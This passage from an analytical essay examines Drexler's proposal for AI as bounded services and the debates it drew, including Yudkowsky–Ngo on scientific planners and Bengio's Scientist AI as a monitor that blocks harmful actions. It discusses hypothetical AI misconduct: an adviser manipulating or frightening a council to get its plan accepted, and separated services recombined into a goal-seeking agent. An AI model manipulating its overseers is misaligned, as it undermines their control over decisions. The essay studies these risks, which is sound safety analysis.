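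This method can find a service for a task that somebody has already defined, but it can't be used to work out that the town needs a survey of the riverbed before anyone designs a bridge. Drexler leaves that to higher-level services, which divide up the work and delegate it. He thinks they can manage without most of the specialists' knowledge. The knowledge needed to run a chemical plant, for example, has "only limited overlap" with the knowledge used in its chemistry, finance and engineering.

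Drexler's evidence for this is thin, though. Companies do work this way, but a plant manager is a person with decades of general knowledge. Drexler also cites a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised without being assigned subjects, but they trained together with the managing component, so they may have adapted to it, as MuZero's network adapted to its search. The example shows that division of labour can arise within one system, but not that engineers can join parts they built separately.

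### Leaving the values to people

No specialist could give the club secretary the values in her calculation. The planning service in Drexler's proposal doesn't need such values, because it offers people a set of options. Suppose bridge A costs 2 million euros and lasts 50 years, B costs 3 million and lasts 80, and C costs 3.2 million and lasts 70. The service can discard C, since B is cheaper and lasts longer, but it leaves the council to choose between A and B. In the planning formula, the service supplies the actions and the probabilities, and people supply the values, V.

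An adviser could still manipulate the choice. Suppose plan X is worth 10 and plan Y is worth 6, but the council has a 30% chance of accepting X and a 90% chance of accepting Y. A rejected plan is worth nothing. If developers train the adviser to get good results in the world, it recommends Y, because Y's expected value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and X's is only 0.3 × 10 = 3. It could do better still by frightening the council into accepting X. Drexler proposes that developers instead score each plan as if the council will follow it. X then scores 10 and Y scores 6, and the adviser gains nothing by pressuring the council. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers whose advice is merely appealing.

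Drexler expects machines to take over decisions where speed matters most, as in missile defence and financial trading, but thinks people will have time to choose among long-term strategies. A large project also involves more small choices than people can make themselves. For these, he suggests services trained on news, history, law and fiction to predict what people would approve of. Such a service would need to know a great deal about human life, so the values would again come from a broad system, even if a narrow one did the searching.

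### Tasks with few precedents

In *Book Review*, a review of the report, Scott Alexander (2019) objected that many tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have too few past examples to train a specialist on. People rely on common sense for such tasks. They presumably have it because they understand thousands of subjects, "from gardening to ballistics", and so have a rough idea of how the world works.

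According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that people will want systems with this kind of knowledge, and that these systems may need new designs, with nearly complete world models and the ability to reason across subjects and learn on the spot. But he argues that such reasoning is still a service, and that the system providing it need not be an agent. His favourite example is translation. A system that translates chemistry books does better if it understands chemistry, history and human motives, but it still only turns one text into another.

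The translation example shows convincingly that a program can have broad knowledge without agency, because knowledge alone doesn't give it a goal. But the reply undermines much of the claim about specialisation, because a service that reasons across all subjects with a nearly complete world model would be a general planner, whatever its owner used it for. Armstrong saw the same difficulty in a module that could write any program on demand.

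### Tools and agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tool AIs, which only answer questions or give advice. He argued that agents would have an economic advantage, because a person who has to approve every step slows a system down, and that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to learn from, which calculations to run and which experiment to try next, while a tool is limited to what people give it. Alexander similarly asked how far agency can be separated from thinking, since people decide where to look, which books to read and which part of a problem to take up first.

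AlphaGo Zero supports part of Gwern's argument. It chose which positions to examine in its search and generated its own training games, and both made it much stronger. But all those choices concerned Go, and the program remained as narrow as Deep Blue, so a system can choose its own data and calculations without acquiring wider aims. Drexler can accept this because he allows for curious, exploring agents during development. A company can then sell a fixed product that no longer explores.

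That arrangement fails when the task is new. GPT-6 Astra had to experiment to learn the rules of the games in ARC-AGI-3. An adviser limited to records of another player's games would learn only what that player happened to test. Gwern's argument is therefore most persuasive for unfamiliar tasks, where a general planner would also be most useful. Experiments in a game are harmless, but people may prefer a slower adviser where a failed experiment could hurt someone.

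Alexander also wondered whether broad reasoners would have to train in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo trained in simulated games, and whether this would produce agents before services. Language models have since learned a great deal about the world by predicting text, without acting in it. Drexler later found this reassuring, since learning a particular task by trial and error seems less hazardous to him than learning everything that way. But developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach these models to reason and use tools, as the trained coordinators show, so the question remains open.

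### One broad model in many roles

In his 2018 talk, Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea. He asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. Predicting the next word of a text turned out to cover the first two. Soon after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model trained on a wide range of web pages.

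A critic who looked back at the report four years later thought it had missed the importance of foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on very varied data and then adapt to many tasks. In the critic's invented example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion and companies work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a foundation model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten cost only $1.009 trillion, so nearly everything else can follow quickly after the first. Specialised models would still have a place, because they are cheaper to run and some jobs, such as translation, need less breadth than running a company.

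The criticism is slightly unfair, because Drexler suggested starting from a network trained for a similar task and training it further. But he pictured many such starting networks rather than a few enormous ones. He later acknowledged that he had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated, but did not refute it. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still considered the services model a good description of practice, since companies adapt general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions.

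Today's deployed systems support this revised version better than the original. In 2019 Alexander, explaining Drexler's view, saw no reason to write one program that both translated languages and played Go. General models now translate, write programs, and play chess at the level of a strong club player. Specialised systems are still used where they perform better or cost less. Stockfish remains far better at chess than the general models, and the trained coordinators save money by giving easier work to cheaper tools.

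The way people use general models can make planning look more separate than it is. MAP's modules, for example, have separate roles, but they use the same abilities because each one has all of GPT-4's knowledge. Similarly, a company that sells a planning service and a chemistry service built on the same model has not shown that either could exist without the other.

### Whether science can do without a planner

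Even if one model provides all the services, it might do much of its work without planning towards a goal. In 2021 Richard Ngo debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They were particularly interested in whether machines could do hard scientific work, such as research on making AI safe, without being dangerous themselves. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised Yudkowsky's side roughly as follows:

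1. A plan with large effects on the world will meet obstacles. To produce one, a system must forecast consequences, notice obstacles and search for ways around them.
2. A long list of shallow rules of thumb is unlikely to be enough for this.
3. Developers select systems that do impressive things, so they will eventually get systems with a general method of planning.
4. This selection does not determine which goals the planning serves.

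Ngo answered that people might get the benefits from systems with less generality or less agency than it would take to destroy the world. Such a system might help with safety research without making long-term plans of its own, state a plan without carrying it out, or work under constraints on how it reasoned. He disliked the word "narrow" in Shah's summary because he also had in mind systems that could answer questions on any subject.

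Yudkowsky replied that AI research of that quality is dangerous because the work is so powerful, whatever method produces it. He compared asking for a safely weak system that does world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water". He also did not think it would help much to have people carry out the plans, because a plan powerful enough to matter could do terrible harm if it served the wrong goal and the people carrying it out did not understand it.

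This is a serious problem for Drexler's menu of options. The council can choose sensibly between two bridges because it understands what a bridge does. If nobody could tell what the options would lead to, choosing among them would give people little control. Shah agreed that such plans are dangerous but was more hopeful, because a plan has to be quite complicated before the people following it fail to notice where it leads. Drexler would add competing services that look for flaws in each proposal, which helps only if at least some of those services are reliable.

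Shah thought much of the disagreement came from different expectations about progress. He expected rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to planning, while he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. The planning tests fit gradual progress better, since language models took about three years to catch up with classical planners. But the models caught up by getting better at planning, as Yudkowsky expected would happen when systems are selected for impressive results. The tests do not show whether the models could have done equally hard work without better planning, or what goals they would pursue outside the tests.

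Yudkowsky also argued that people prove theorems by reusing abilities that evolved for making stone axes and dealing with one another, so a machine that learned to prove theorems might be able to do those other things too. A reader replied that people had to reuse abilities because evolution never selected them for mathematics, and that a machine trained directly on mathematics may not need such general ones. Chess engines support the reader's point, since direct training made them superb at chess but unable to do anything else. Scientific research is much less self-contained than chess, though, and a researcher often has to deal with suppliers, broken equipment and colleagues.

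### A late payoff for planning

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 for something like the sharper change. He described general intelligence as essentially one algorithm for planning in unfamiliar situations, which is useful only when combined with a rich world model. If so, planning could be a distinct component and still be almost useless by itself. This would explain why the General Problem Solver achieved so little. AlphaGo Zero shows the same pattern on a small scale, since its search helped much only once its network was well trained. These examples make the idea plausible, but they don't establish that people rely on a single algorithm. The difficulties people have after frontal lobe damage suggest an executive with several parts.

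In 2022, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman proposed a different division, between short-term skill and long-term planning. They expected machines to far surpass people at tasks with quick feedback, such as writing a program or proving a theorem, but to have a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy, because the world is too unpredictable for extra calculation to help much. If so, people with good short-term tools could compete with a machine that has long-term goals.

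Short-term prediction and long-term planning may not be so easy to separate. Suppose a plan has twenty steps and works only if the planner predicts every step correctly. A planner who is right 90% of the time at each step will succeed in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of cases. One who is right 95% of the time will succeed in about 36%, so better short-term prediction roughly triples the long-term plan's chance of success. Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger where chance sets a limit that no planner can improve on, or where people can stop after each step and plan again.

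Alexander reports a different worry, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that would apply even if machines never planned far ahead. Services may become very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as getting clicks, but remain worse at vague ones, such as giving readers something of value. People would then still control the long-term goals but have much better tools for pursuing some than others.

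### Building the world model without the planner

Proposals for powerful but safe AI often depend on keeping knowledge separate from goal-directed planning. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations and assign each a probability, and another would use the theories to answer questions. In the planning formula, Scientist AI would estimate P(*s* | *a*), the probability of an outcome given some actions, but it would have no V and would not maximise anything.

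Researchers could use Scientist AI to test hypotheses or to guard an agent built by someone else. The agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of the action causing serious harm, and software would block it if the chance was too high. LLM-Modulo divides the work similarly, but Scientist AI would check actions using learned theories instead of exactly stated rules.

If knowledge and planning separate this cleanly, anyone with access to the system could recombine them. A short program could query it about thousands of possible actions and carry out the one most likely to achieve some goal. Drexler likewise concedes that there is no sharp boundary between the safe services he proposes and dangerous agents, and he expects advanced services to make such agents easier to build.

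If planning and skills do not separate cleanly, a system trained only to give good answers may learn to plan in order to find them. Leela's network learned to look ahead although its designers trained it only to choose moves and judge positions. A Scientist AI that looked ahead only to answer questions, without trying to change the world, could still be safe. We can't learn from chess whether training would keep looking ahead separate from trying to change the world, because a chess network has nothing to influence except the game.
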